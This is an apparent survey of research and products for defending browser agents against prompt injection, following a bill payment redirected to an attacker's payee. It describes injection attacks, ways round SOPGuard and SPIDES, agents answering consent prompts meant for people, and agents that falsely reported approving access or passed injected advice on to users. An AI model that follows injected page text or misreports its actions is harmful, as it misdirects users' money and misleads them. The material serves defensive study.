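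An attacker can target this step by tricking the model into treating the text it is about to write as coming only from the current page. In a sample of 100 cases, handwritten attacks barely raised the rate of leaks. Attacks that a second model refined over many attempts raised it slightly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

#### The tests

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often existing agentic browsers leak private data from one site to another. They tested five browsers, proposed SOPGuard in response to the results, and ran it on the same benchmark. SOPBench has ten categories of source page, such as banking, email and pharmacy, and five of destination page, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic. In a typical run, the agent first handles private information on a source page. The user then gives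 it an ordinary task on a destination page that contains an injected request for that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't count.

BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked data from banking pages in 27% to 100% of runs with GPT-5.4 and handwritten injections, depending on the destination. When a model refined the injections, the range was 50% to 100%. Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked banking data in 10 of 15 runs with handwritten injections. These rates are far above those in the latest system cards, partly because the models are older and the tests are different.

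The benchmark also covers leaks that involve no attacker. When a page contained a frame from another origin and the user asked the agent to summarize the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the box every time. When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected text, it never leaked data.

Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the violation rate to 0.00 in both kinds of test. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, but they took 2.07% to 5.79% longer and the extra model calls cost money. Some of the improvement comes from how the test counts violations. Transfers that the user approves no longer count, even though a user who approves everything would still lose the data.

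#### What happens to the bill

If the user names the payee and the agent types that name into the bank's form, the text has no web origin, so SOPGuard doesn't intervene. If the payee comes from attacker.example, SOPGuard pauses the agent before it types the name and shows a warning that names both origins. This pause could stop the agent from entering the wrong payee on the right site, which Agent Origin Sets can't do. It would also stop the agent from entering the attacker's payee in a form at wallet.example without the user's approval.

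An attacker could get around SOPGuard in at least two ways. A false payee in another customer's payment reference has the bank's own origin, so it passes the check. SOPGuard also checks only the text that the agent types, so it would not react if injected text led the agent to click on a payee already saved in the bank's list. The comparison of origins works in both directions, but SOPBench tests only whether private data gets out, while the bill attack brings an attacker's data in. Wang and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well SOPGuard protects a payment.

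### CELLMATE

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that checks each outgoing request against a policy for the current task, regardless of where the text the agent read came from. It checks requests rather than clicks because a click on the same spot on the screen might open a message or delete it. Anything that changes a user's account eventually sends a request to the site, and that request usually has a clear meaning.

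So that the extension can identify what each request does, Meng and colleagues propose that each site publish an agent sitemap, which matches request addresses and methods to named actions such as `ViewCart` and `PlaceOrder`. The site or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies the task needs and fills in any values. The model receives only the task and the policy descriptions, so hostile pages can't influence it. The user then reviews the selection, and CELLMATE enforces it for the rest of the session.

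In the paper's main example, the user allows the agent to check out on Amazon if the total is under $50. The total isn't in the request that places the order, so the extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it. A price limit alone would let a hijacked agent place two $49 orders, so a policy can also limit how many times the agent may perform an action.

#### The tests

To test the enforcement in the worst case, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with scripts that carried out an attacker's plan directly. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The scripts attempted 12 attacks from an existing benchmark, including deleting projects, stealing access tokens and giving the attacker access to the account, and CELLMATE blocked all of them.

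All of these attacks used actions that the task didn't need. Meng and colleagues state that CELLMATE can't prevent misuse of an action that the policy allows. An agent with permission to comment could still post whatever the attacker wanted.

They also tested whether three language models could choose the right policies for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. The models were right in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and type of task. They did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a maximum price, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of 32 retail tasks. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart and chose a policy for adding items to the cart under a price limit. In a GitLab test, the extension added 7.25% to page-loading time with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300.

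#### What happens to the bill

CELLMATE refuses tasks that don't say which site to use, so the user would have to name the bank. It would then block the payment at wallet.example, because it denies requests to sites unrelated to the task.

At the bank, the result depends on how detailed its policies are. A policy modelled on the Amazon example would allow one payment of up to £84.20, and the attacker could receive it. But a condition can use any value in the request or on the page, so the bank could publish a policy that requires the payee to match the one the user intended. CELLMATE would then stop the injected payment, wherever the agent had found the wrong payee, and allow the genuine one. Meng and colleagues did not test a policy like this.

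The main obstacle is that the bank has to publish and maintain all of this. Meng and colleagues, who wrote a sitemap of 51 GitLab actions by hand, compare the work to writing API documentation and argue that sites have good reason to protect their users. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, users are no worse off than today, but they may believe they are better protected than they are.

### SPIDES

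Like SOPGuard, SPIDES tracks where information came from, but at a finer scale than the origin. Zverev and colleagues argue that origins are the wrong unit for an agent. Copying a product name from a shop to a search engine is usually harmless even though it crosses origins, while copying a private email address into a public profile on the same site can be harmful even though it stays within one origin.

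#### Labels and hidden text

The user keeps a list of trusted origins, which must include every site where they have an account. Those sites add two labels to the elements of their pages:

- **Integrity** is Trusted if the site's operator vouches for the content and Untrusted if it doesn't, as with a customer review.
- **Readers** is the set of origins allowed to receive the content. A saved card number, for example, might be readable only by the user and the shop.

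SPIDES treats everything from other origins as Untrusted and public.

The agent starts with only the user's task in its context. SPIDES replaces untrusted or confidential content on a page with a placeholder, so the agent knows that something is there but can't read it. The agent can have an isolated second model process the hidden text, but the result is hidden too. The agent can also ask to see the text itself, but its whole context then takes on that text's restrictions for the rest of the task, because what it read might influence anything it does afterwards.

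SPIDES tests each action for integrity, confidentiality, or both before the agent takes it. An action passes the integrity test if neither the agent's context nor the action's inputs contain anything Untrusted. It passes the confidentiality test if the destination is allowed to read all the data involved. Clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site must pass the integrity test because it may use the user's account. Typing without submitting needs to pass only one of the two tests. If an action fails the required test, SPIDES asks the user for approval.

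#### The tests

MicroNet, the test environment for SPIDES, consists of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The attacks, some same-origin and some cross-origin, aim to steal data or trigger unauthorized actions. For most attacks, Zverev and colleagues had the test software replace the model's actions with the attacker's once the injected text reached the model, whether or not the model would have followed it. The results therefore show what each defence blocks after the model has failed, not how often real models fail.

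| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, across five models |
|---|---|
| SPIDES | 0% |
| UCM, which hides untrusted text but lets short answers about it through | 4.6% to 6.8% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% |

SOPGuard did badly mainly because many of the attacks stayed within one origin or triggered actions without moving text between sites, and it isn't designed to stop either kind. In one attack, a direct message on a social network got the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. This attack succeeded in all 25 runs against SOPGuard and in none against SPIDES.

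The UCM result is more relevant to the bill. UCM blocked every injected instruction, but attacks using false data succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs because the attacker could still influence the short answers that UCM passed to the agent. One such answer could be an account number, which would be enough to redirect a payment.

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and the test assumed a user who always tells safe requests from unsafe ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed 86% of ordinary tasks under SPIDES, compared with about 91% without a defence. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent completed more tasks under SPIDES than without a defence, because the model's safety filters had been blocking attachments that contained login details, which SPIDES hid from the main model. The estimated cost per task was $0.37 to $1.42, roughly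 twice the cost without a defence.

#### What happens to the bill

Text on attacker.example is Untrusted, so the agent sees a placeholder instead of the false payee and pays the supplier that the user named, without asking for approval. If the agent reveals the hidden text and follows it, pressing the button at either the bank or the wallet fails the integrity test, and SPIDES prompts the user for approval first. SPIDES could also catch a false payee in another customer's payment reference, which SOPGuard would miss. For this to work, the bank must have labelled the reference as Untrusted, because SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as Trusted.

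Zverev and colleagues guarantee that actions such as payments use only Trusted data unless the user approves, but their published rules for typing and clicking don't obviously ensure this. Suppose the agent copies a hidden, Untrusted account number into the bank's form without revealing it. Typing passes the confidentiality test because the account number is public, and public data may go anywhere. The click that submits the payment also seems to pass, because the agent's context is still clean and the click has no Untrusted input of its own. Zverev and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind, and an agent that already has the payee from the user would have little reason to copy an account number.

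### Which limits stop which payment

The table assumes that the user named both the bank and the payee:

| Limit | Payment at wallet.example | Wrong payee at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely, but helps little against false data |
| User Alignment Critic | May veto it | May veto it if the metadata includes the payee |
| Agent Origin Sets | Blocked, unless the gating function admits the wallet | Not blocked |
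| Trail of Bits' rule | Blocked once the agent has read another origin | Blocked, unless the false payee is on the bank's own pages |
| SOPGuard | User must approve if the agent types text from another origin | The same, so a false payee on the bank's own pages gets through |
| CELLMATE | Blocked | Blocked only if the bank publishes a condition on the payee |
| SPIDES | Hidden from the agent, or the user must approve | The same, if the bank labels its pages correctly |

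Most of these limits work less well if the user says only "pay my electricity bill" and leaves the agent to find the account number on an invoice. SOPGuard would interrupt the genuine payment as well as the fraudulent one, though its warning would show the site each number came from. A payee condition in CELLMATE would have no value to check the payee against, because the model that fills in the values reads only the user's task. SPIDES could let the genuine payment through without prompting the user if the invoice is on the supplier's site and the user has listed that site as trusted. If the invoice arrived by email, SPIDES would probably label the account number Untrusted whether it was genuine or not.

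## Asking the user to confirm the action

SOPGuard and SPIDES ask the user to confirm an action when they can't establish that it is safe. This makes sense because the user knows, for example, which supplier they meant to pay. But approval binds a payment to the user's intent only if the prompt describes the payment accurately and the browser then makes that payment and no other.

### What an approval needs to do

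Suppose the agent has filled in the bank's form with £84.20 and the attacker's payee, and a prompt asks the user to approve. The prompt can stop the injected payment only if it meets three conditions:

- **Neither the page nor the agent can write the prompt or answer it.** If the prompt is on the bank's page, the agent can press the button itself, a problem that WebMCP's proposed call for user input shares. If the agent writes the prompt, injected text can lead it to name the electricity supplier when the form names someone else.
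- **The prompt shows the parameters that will execute.** "Approve this payment?" reads the same for either payee. SOPGuard's warning names the two origins involved, which helps, but the user also needs to see the payee and the amount.
- **The approval covers only those parameters.** Otherwise a script could change the payee after the user approves, or the agent could make two payments on one approval.

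Agents do answer prompts meant for people. In *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026), agents based on six models visited mock websites that opened with a cookie pop-up. According to the project page, agents without privacy instructions accepted the cookies in 84.5% of the 6,169 trials in which they explicitly answered the pop-up. Agents may be more careful with payments, but a site can't assume that a person answered its own pop-up.

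Even if a prompt meets all three conditions, the user still has to notice that the payee is wrong. This is easy if the form shows an unfamiliar name, but hard if it shows the supplier's name with someone else's account number, because few people know their supplier's account number.

### Permission from a gesture on a trusted control

The idea of a control that the requesting program can't forge predates browser agents. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues considered how apps could get access to things like a phone's camera without interrupting the user or getting more access than they needed.

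One solution is the access control gadget, a small control that the operating system provides for a particular resource, such as a button for the camera. An app places the gadget in its own interface. When the user presses it, the system gives the app access to the camera. The user doesn't see a separate permission prompt, because pressing the button already shows what they want. Microsoft's *User-driven access control*, a patent on the idea, also covers gestures in the app that reveal what the user wants.

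Another approach grants whichever request arrives right after a user's click. A malicious app can send its request first and claim a click meant for another app. User activation in browsers has a similar weakness, because any script on the page can use a recent gesture. A gadget avoids this problem by tying the gesture to one operation.

Unlike a camera button, a payment button can mean something different each time, so for the bill, the gadget would have to display the payee and the £84.20 next to the button. It would also have to ignore the agent's simulated clicks. A browser could probably do this for its own agent, but less easily for one that controls the whole computer's mouse.

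### When current products ask

#### Chrome

Chrome's agent shows the user a plan and starts work once they approve it. Nathan Parker describes three kinds of prompt that can follow. Chrome asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites. It also asks before the agent signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. The agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

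For the bill, the prompt about the banking site comes too early, because the agent hasn't entered a payee yet. The last prompt comes at the right time, but Google's descriptions differ on how dependable it is. When auto browse launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy or post button themselves. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over to finalize a financial transaction, and that the safeguards don't guarantee protection. Berschadski, however, writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action.

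If the user does take over, they see the bank's own form with the payee the agent entered. The agent can't misdescribe that form, and the user authorizes what it contains. This meets the conditions fairly well as long as the bank's page is accurate, but a user who assumes the agent filled in the form correctly may submit it without reading it.

#### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome would not pay the bill, because Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode. In the original pilot, users could confirm purchases, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

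For other actions, the user chooses between three modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. Manual mode in the older side panel instead has the user approve a plan, after which Claude asks only about sensitive steps. In Auto mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews each action for safety and asks only when it considers this necessary. Skip mode has no routine approvals or automatic checks. In all three modes, Claude still needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information. Granting an outside application access to an account, as in Hossen's test, would presumably require this permission.

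Anthropic doesn't explain how it enforces the prohibitions. One of them covers "completing instructions from emails or web content", which software could hardly detect without a model's judgment.

#### ChatGPT

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users of the discontinued agent mode to ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser on OpenAI's servers. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening a new site in that browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site. Whichever setting they choose, ChatGPT is designed to ask before payments, bookings and other hard-to-reverse actions.

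The ChatGPT desktop app has its own browser with similar rules. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that instructions from a website can't authorize a sensitive action. ChatGPT tells the user what sensitive information it will send, where and why, and asks for confirmation immediately before sending it.

In the cloud browser, the confirmation appears in the chat. A bank's page can't write to the chat directly, but the model normally can. If the model writes the confirmation, it may name the supplier even though the form contains another payee. OpenAI does not say whether the payee and amount in the confirmation come from the form or from the model.

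#### Fixed rules and model judgments

Injected text can't change a fixed list of sites, but it might persuade a model that the next step isn't a payment. The makers' documents don't always say which of these triggers a prompt, so parts of this table are inferred:

| Product | Prompts that seem to follow a fixed rule | Prompts that seem to depend on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Opening a site on the sensitive list, signing in with a saved password | Purchases, payments and messages |
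| Claude for Chrome | Each action in Manual mode in the newer panel | Anything that Auto mode's safety review considers risky |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Opening a new site under the default setting | Payments and bookings, and unsafe-looking sites under Auto approve |

The fixed rules for asking the user to confirm mostly cover access to a site. Asking for confirmation of the payment itself, where the payee matters, usually depends on a model detecting that it is about to pay.

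### Consent integrity

Security researchers have found that approval steps are open to misdirection. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a property called consent integrity to address this. The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the one the user signs. Cryptocurrency hardware wallets apply the same principle by showing each transaction on their own display, in case software on the connected computer has altered it.

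Under Weng's definition, a trusted program outside the agent observes the real action and describes everything about it that matters for security. The user sees and answers this description through a channel the agent can't display anything in or otherwise use. The approval covers that exact action. Weng accepts that no program can interpret every action, so the practical goal is to label anything unclear as uninspectable instead of letting it through without a prompt.

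Weng's prototype is for coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer. It ties each approval to a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the exact command, so changing the command invalidates the approval. In a test, it refused all three commands substituted after approval. The prototype doesn't include the protected display or the system that would intercept everything an agent does, and Weng assumes both exist.

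To test the command analysis, Weng used two public collections written by other people:

| Collection | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs | 1,330 | 405 identified as dangerous, 792 marked uninspectable, 10.0% passed without a prompt |
| Examples of normal use | 28,798 | 87.0% marked uninspectable, 4.1% passed without a prompt |

All the abuses that got through used programs on the prototype's trusted list, while most of the uninspectable everyday commands used programs that weren't on it. A longer list would therefore reduce prompts but let more abuses through. At the tested setting, users would be prompted for about 19 in 20 ordinary commands, which few people would put up with for long.

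Payments should be easier to describe than commands, because a bank's form usually has separate fields for the payee and the amount, while a command's effect can be hidden in encoded text.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, apply consent integrity to browser agents and implement the parts that Weng assumes. Their browser handles an action as follows:

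1. It marks all text from web pages as untrusted before the model reads it.
2. When the agent is about to submit a form, software reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. It ignores the agent's description and does not rely on the label on the button.
3. The software compares these values with the user's typed task. It marks the action as elevated risk if the user didn't mention the recipient or amount, or didn't ask for anything of this kind.
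4. The browser shows the details on a card outside the page, with Deny as the most prominent option. If everything matches the task, the user can approve with a single tap.
5. As the request leaves the browser, the software checks the recipient and amount again, and cancels the action if either has changed.

In the injected bill payment, the card would show the attacker's payee and £84.20, with a warning that the payee didn't come from the user. If the page swapped the payee after approval, the last step would cancel the payment. The design therefore meets all three conditions, but it gives the bank no evidence that the user approved the payment. Passkeys and payment confirmations, which a later section covers, can provide that evidence.

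The published algorithm may mishandle account numbers. It finds the recipient by looking for email addresses and for fields with names such as `iban`, `address` and `payee`. A British bank's form often has separate fields for the payee's name, sort code and account number, so the card could show the supplier's name and leave out the attacker's account number. If the algorithm included account numbers, it would also flag the genuine payment whenever the user had typed only the supplier's name.

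#### The tests

Irshad and colleagues built 24 scenarios on local web pages, 13 of them attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. The attacks included hidden form fields, misleading button labels and a payee that changed after approval. A server recorded what the agent actually submitted. The main results combine 293 trials across five models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Prompts per ordinary task |
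|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without marking page text as untrusted | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary prompt barely helped, even though it interrupted the user about as often as the card did. Marking page text as untrusted did not change the attack success rate, so the protection came from the later steps.

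Irshad and colleagues ran the test with a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user denied every action that the card marked as elevated risk, so a rule that blocked those actions automatically would have produced the same 0%. The result shows that the software recognized the attacks in these scenarios, but not that a person would read the card and refuse.

The comparison with the ordinary prompt also tests more than the effect of accurate information. The card's simulated user also had a warning based on a comparison with the task, while the ordinary prompt's simulated user had to judge from the label alone and refused only if the label named an alarming action that the task didn't call for. Irshad and colleagues nevertheless attribute the entire gap to what the user sees.

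The card never wrongly blocked an ordinary task, but the ordinary tasks were designed to suit it. Whenever a form sent something to an outside recipient, the user's task named that recipient. No task resembled "pay my electricity bill", where the agent has to find the payee. The evidence is also uneven across models. Only two ran the full set of scenarios with three repetitions, while the other three contributed 7 to 20 trials each to the comparison between no confirmation and the card. The paper mostly refers to 24 scenarios, but one passage on its limitations refers to ten.

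### When the approved request has a different effect

A request can stay exactly as the user approved it and still have a different effect, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. Suppose the user approves a payment of £84.20 to a saved payee called "Electricity", but someone has changed the account number stored under that name. The confirmation card shows the expected payee, and the request doesn't change between approval and payment, yet the money goes to the wrong account.

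The paper proposes EffectGuard, which tries out a risky action without committing it, so that approval can apply to the result. A browser can't try out a payment inside a bank's systems, so the bank would have to provide a preview that shows the full account details.

A related problem arises when the agent itself changed the saved payee earlier in the task, because editing a payee and paying a bill can each look acceptable alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks earlier steps and shows the user what the next one would complete. It reports that the ledger sharply reduced unsafe effects when it controlled which actions could run. Before the bill payment, such a prompt could show that the agent changed the account number a few minutes earlier.

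### Do people read the prompts?

Confirmation depends on the user paying attention, and people tend to stop reading warnings they see often. The blog tianpan.co (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The blog also cites a 2013 study in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections.

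These figures are suggestive but don't show how many bad actions people approve. Even a careful user will approve almost everything if almost everything the agent proposes is legitimate. An overall approval rate doesn't measure how often people approve a payment to a payee they didn't choose, which is the number that matters for the bill.

Giving people a better view of the agent's work may not make their decisions about it more accurate. In one experiment, a new design helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. One difficulty was that their idea of a correct result changed as they worked. Checking a bill payment should be easier, at least when the user has already chosen the payee and the amount.

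### Fewer and more specific prompts

One response to fatigue is to ask less often and make each question more useful. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, which offers users permissions limited in scope when an agent tries to use an outside tool. For a bill, such a permission might allow one payment of up to £84.20 to a named supplier. In a study with 16 people, participants adopted scoped permissions 3.5 times more often with ConLeash, and 15 of them preferred it. The study was small, but it is encouraging evidence that people will use more specific permissions. Their preference for ConLeash doesn't show that it helps them catch attacks.

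Software could also answer some prompts for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that learns from a user's past decisions about sharing data with agents. It predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history, and a record of one to four queries raised it by 10.8%. A stricter confidence threshold increased accuracy to 94.4% but left more decisions to the user.

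Even 94.4% would be too low for approving payments automatically. The system also predicts decisions about data access, where past choices are probably a better guide than for payments. A user who has approved the electricity bill every month has shown that they want to pay the supplier, but that is no reason to approve a payment of the same amount to a new account.

With the Verifiable Action Card, a more cautious design, users still have to confirm almost every payment, but they see a prominent warning only when a payment doesn't match the task. Irshad and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether this keeps people attentive. It would be useful to have people approve a long series of genuine payments, then show them one with the wrong payee and compare how many notice it with the card and with an ordinary prompt.

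## Checking the request at the service against the user's task

Someone who confirms a payment compares the payee on the screen with the one they had in mind. The bank could make this comparison if it had a record of what the user asked for. It could then refuse the injected payment even if the agent had followed the injected text and the user had stopped reading confirmation prompts. Hossen built such a check and tested it on browser agents.

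### Tuples and envelopes

An authority tuple consists of the parameters that identify an action. For the electricity bill, it is (payee, amount). The authority envelope is the set of all tuples that the user's task authorizes. If τ(r) is the tuple of a request r and E is the envelope, the service follows one rule:

complete r if and only if τ(r) ∈ E

The service must fix E, the set it compares the request with, before the agent reads any page. Text on a page can then change the request the agent sends, but not E. The service doesn't need to see the agent's reasoning or the pages it visited.

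The user asked for £84.20 to go to a named supplier, so E = {(supplier, £84.20)}. The bank completes that payment because its tuple is in E. The injected payment has the tuple (attacker, £84.20), which is not in E, so the bank refuses it.

Suppose the user had named the supplier but no amount. The envelope would be E = {(supplier, a) : a > 0}. The bank would still refuse to pay the attacker, but a hostile page could get the agent to send the supplier £8,420. That would be a nuisance, though the attacker would gain nothing and the supplier would probably refund the money. Naming the amount but not the payee would be much worse, because the envelope would include (attacker, £84.20).

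The tuple also has to contain every parameter that matters. Utility payments usually include a reference number that determines whose account the supplier credits. If the bank left it out of the tuple, injected text could make the agent change the reference number so that the user pays the attacker's electricity bill. Checking that a tuple is in the set also doesn't prevent the same payment from being repeated, so the bank should remove the tuple once it has made the payment.

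### Hossen's experiment

Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents used an open-source browser framework and read pages as text, without screenshots. A local server simulated all the parties, each on its own origin, and recorded every completed action.

In the consent-grant scenario, the user asks only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on that page links to an access review and describes it as an unfinished step. The review is a consent screen on another origin, where an outside application requests access to the user's account. Its tuple is (client, account, scope), where the client is the application and the scope is the permissions it requests. In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the tuple is the address that will receive the account's events. The envelope is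 empty in both scenarios because the user named neither an application nor an address.

Hossen varied the task and the page in four ways:

- **Attack**: the page contains the injected note, and the task authorizes no tuple.
- **Authorized**: the task itself requests the action and gives the client and account, or the webhook address.
- **Near-miss**: the task names one account, but the page requests access to another. Only the consent scenario has this condition.
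- **Benign**: the task is the same as in the attack, but a harmless note replaces the injected one.

The check, which Hossen calls the authority envelope gate, runs in the server's code for the final request. The agent's instructions don't mention it.

| Condition | Unauthorized or requested actions completed, no defence | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, consent grant | 53 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
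| Attack, webhook | 20 of 20 | 0 of 17 |
| Authorized | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |
| Near-miss | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
| Benign | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 |

The agents sent the unauthorized request in all 70 gated attack runs, and the server rejected it every time. But the gate rejects everything when the envelope is empty, so a server that refused all requests would have done just as well. The gate also let through all 73 authorized actions and rejected the near-misses that reached it, which is better evidence for it. An envelope that named only the application would have let Claude Haiku 4.5 approve access to the wrong account, which it tried to do in every near-miss run.

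In the 70 gated attack runs, the agents often tried again after a refusal, sending 103 requests in all, so a service has to apply the check to every attempt.

#### Telling the model the rule

Hossen also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same policy as an instruction, telling the model that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, and one of ten authorized tasks failed.

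The same instruction seemed to work far better on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. Those pages used standard consent wording and addresses that identified each party's role, and their code marked the injected note as untrusted. The two versions differed in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the model may well have relied on the labels. Real attackers don't label their text, so a test on the labelled pages alone would have made the instruction look much safer than it is. No attack got past the gate on either version.

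Other changes to the wording had mixed effects. Hossen tried three designs for the consent page, including one that asked the reader to review the details before approving. Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the request in all ten runs of each design, although the requested permission had the word "privileged" in its name. The wording and position of the injected note mattered more. These results come from the labelled pages:

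| Model | Direct note in the main text | Less direct note in small print |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The 73 successes in 73 runs therefore can't be taken as the success rate of injection in general.

#### What the agents reported

The gate stopped the actions, but the injected text still reached the user through the agent's final answer. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent listed approving the access review as a next step, usually in the note's words. In two others, it falsely reported that it had approved the access. The agent never warned the user that the note contained a request outside the task.

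A user who follows this advice will open the consent screen and approve the request personally, and a gate that covers only agents would not stop them. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user. A clearer refusal may also help. In the webhook scenario, the error page stated that the server could not add the address, and every agent reported the failure correctly. The error page in the consent scenario stated only that the review could not be completed.

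#### Limits of the experiment

Each scenario had one main injected note, and each attack or gate cell had only 5 to 10 runs on the same pages. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The test server had no login step and, unlike some real services, never required users to re-enter a password before an approval.

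The gate also received a correct envelope every time. In some runs, Hossen wrote the envelope by hand. In the rest, a simple program extracted it from the task. The program recognized only the two sentence patterns used in the authorized tasks and returned an empty envelope for anything else. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), which studies a similar check on agents' tool calls, has the same limitation because its researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for each task.

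A real bank would need to know which sessions an agent is driving and to receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to. It would also have to check every type of request that could produce the same result. If it checked single payments but not standing orders, injected text could send the agent to the standing-order page. For requests that contain their whole tuple, like most payments, software on the user's side could run the comparison instead, as CELLMATE does with its policies. A consent grant is harder to check on the user's side because only the service knows the details of the pending request.

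### From a sentence to an envelope

People write their requests in ordinary language, not in two fixed patterns, so something has to translate each request into an envelope. Researchers have tried this at two levels of detail.

#### Natural-language slices

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth, in which each service works out for itself which requests the task implies:

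1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends it to every service involved.
2. A language model at each service translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model has no access to web pages.
3. Ordinary software reduces the program to the part that determines one request, which Sharma and colleagues call a natural-language slice.
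4. The service completes a request only if the action and every parameter match the slice. Otherwise, it asks the user.

For the electricity bill, the bank's slice would contain a payment of £84.20 to the supplier. A slice can also contain a calculation. In the paper's example, a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from a Chase account. Citi reports a signed balance of $1,200, and Chase divides it by four. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 but asks the user about one of $301. A fixed list of tuples could not express this, because nobody knows the amount when the task begins.

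Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 requests that departed from them, for example by changing a payee or ignoring a budget. When the tasks were fully specified, PAuth authorized all 100 without involving the user and blocked all 634 wrong requests. With the original wording, it authorized 71 tasks and asked the user about the other 29 because they left out a value or referred to a file.

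Those are strong results, but the researchers rewrote the incomplete tasks themselves and assume that the user's task is unambiguous. They argue that translation errors would nearly always cause an unnecessary prompt, since a faulty slice is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This seems right for payees but is less reassuring for conditions, because a translation that dropped a budget limit would allow purchases the user had ruled out. PAuth also reduces privacy, since every service involved reads the whole task.

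#### Matching tasks to scopes

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a coarser check. A trusted proxy records the user's request and passes it to the authorization server, which issues the agent's access permissions. When the agent asks for permission to use a tool, a language model on that server judges whether the task needs the tool.

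El Helou and colleagues generated tasks that required one, two or three tools and mixed the correct permission requests with wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the matching:

| Tools needed | Approvals that were correct | Needed tools that it approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 93% | 99% |
| Two | 89% | 82% |
| Three | 81% | 57% |

An agent usually needs all of its tools to finish a task, so the chance that a wrong refusal blocks the task grows with the number of tools. If the matcher approves each of three needed tools 57% of the time, independently, it approves all three in 19% of tasks (0.57³). El Helou and colleagues report that under-scoping (refusing permissions the task needs) reached 78% for three-tool tasks. On a second dataset, whose task descriptions were more explicit about the steps, the model approved 86% of the needed tools even in three-tool tasks.

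*CAPMAS* (2026) improved on this with a small model trained to match requests to tool descriptions. It reports a perfect retrieval rate of about 91% for the required permissions, averaged across El Helou and colleagues' dataset and one other.

Even perfect scope matching would not protect the bill payment, because the permission covers a tool and not its parameters. The matcher would correctly match the task of paying a bill to the bank's payment tool, and the agent could then use that tool to pay anyone. Scope matching checks whether the user asked for this kind of action, whereas PAuth also checks the payee and amount.

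#### Where the errors arise

Comparing a request with an envelope is easy, so most errors probably come from constructing the envelope. *FAVA* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Its system builds a graph of permissions from text and uses a formal solver to decide what they allow. The system made 76 errors in 801 cases, which the paper attributes mainly to extracting information from text. In one case, the system missed a restriction, so the solver allowed an action that the restriction would have blocked.

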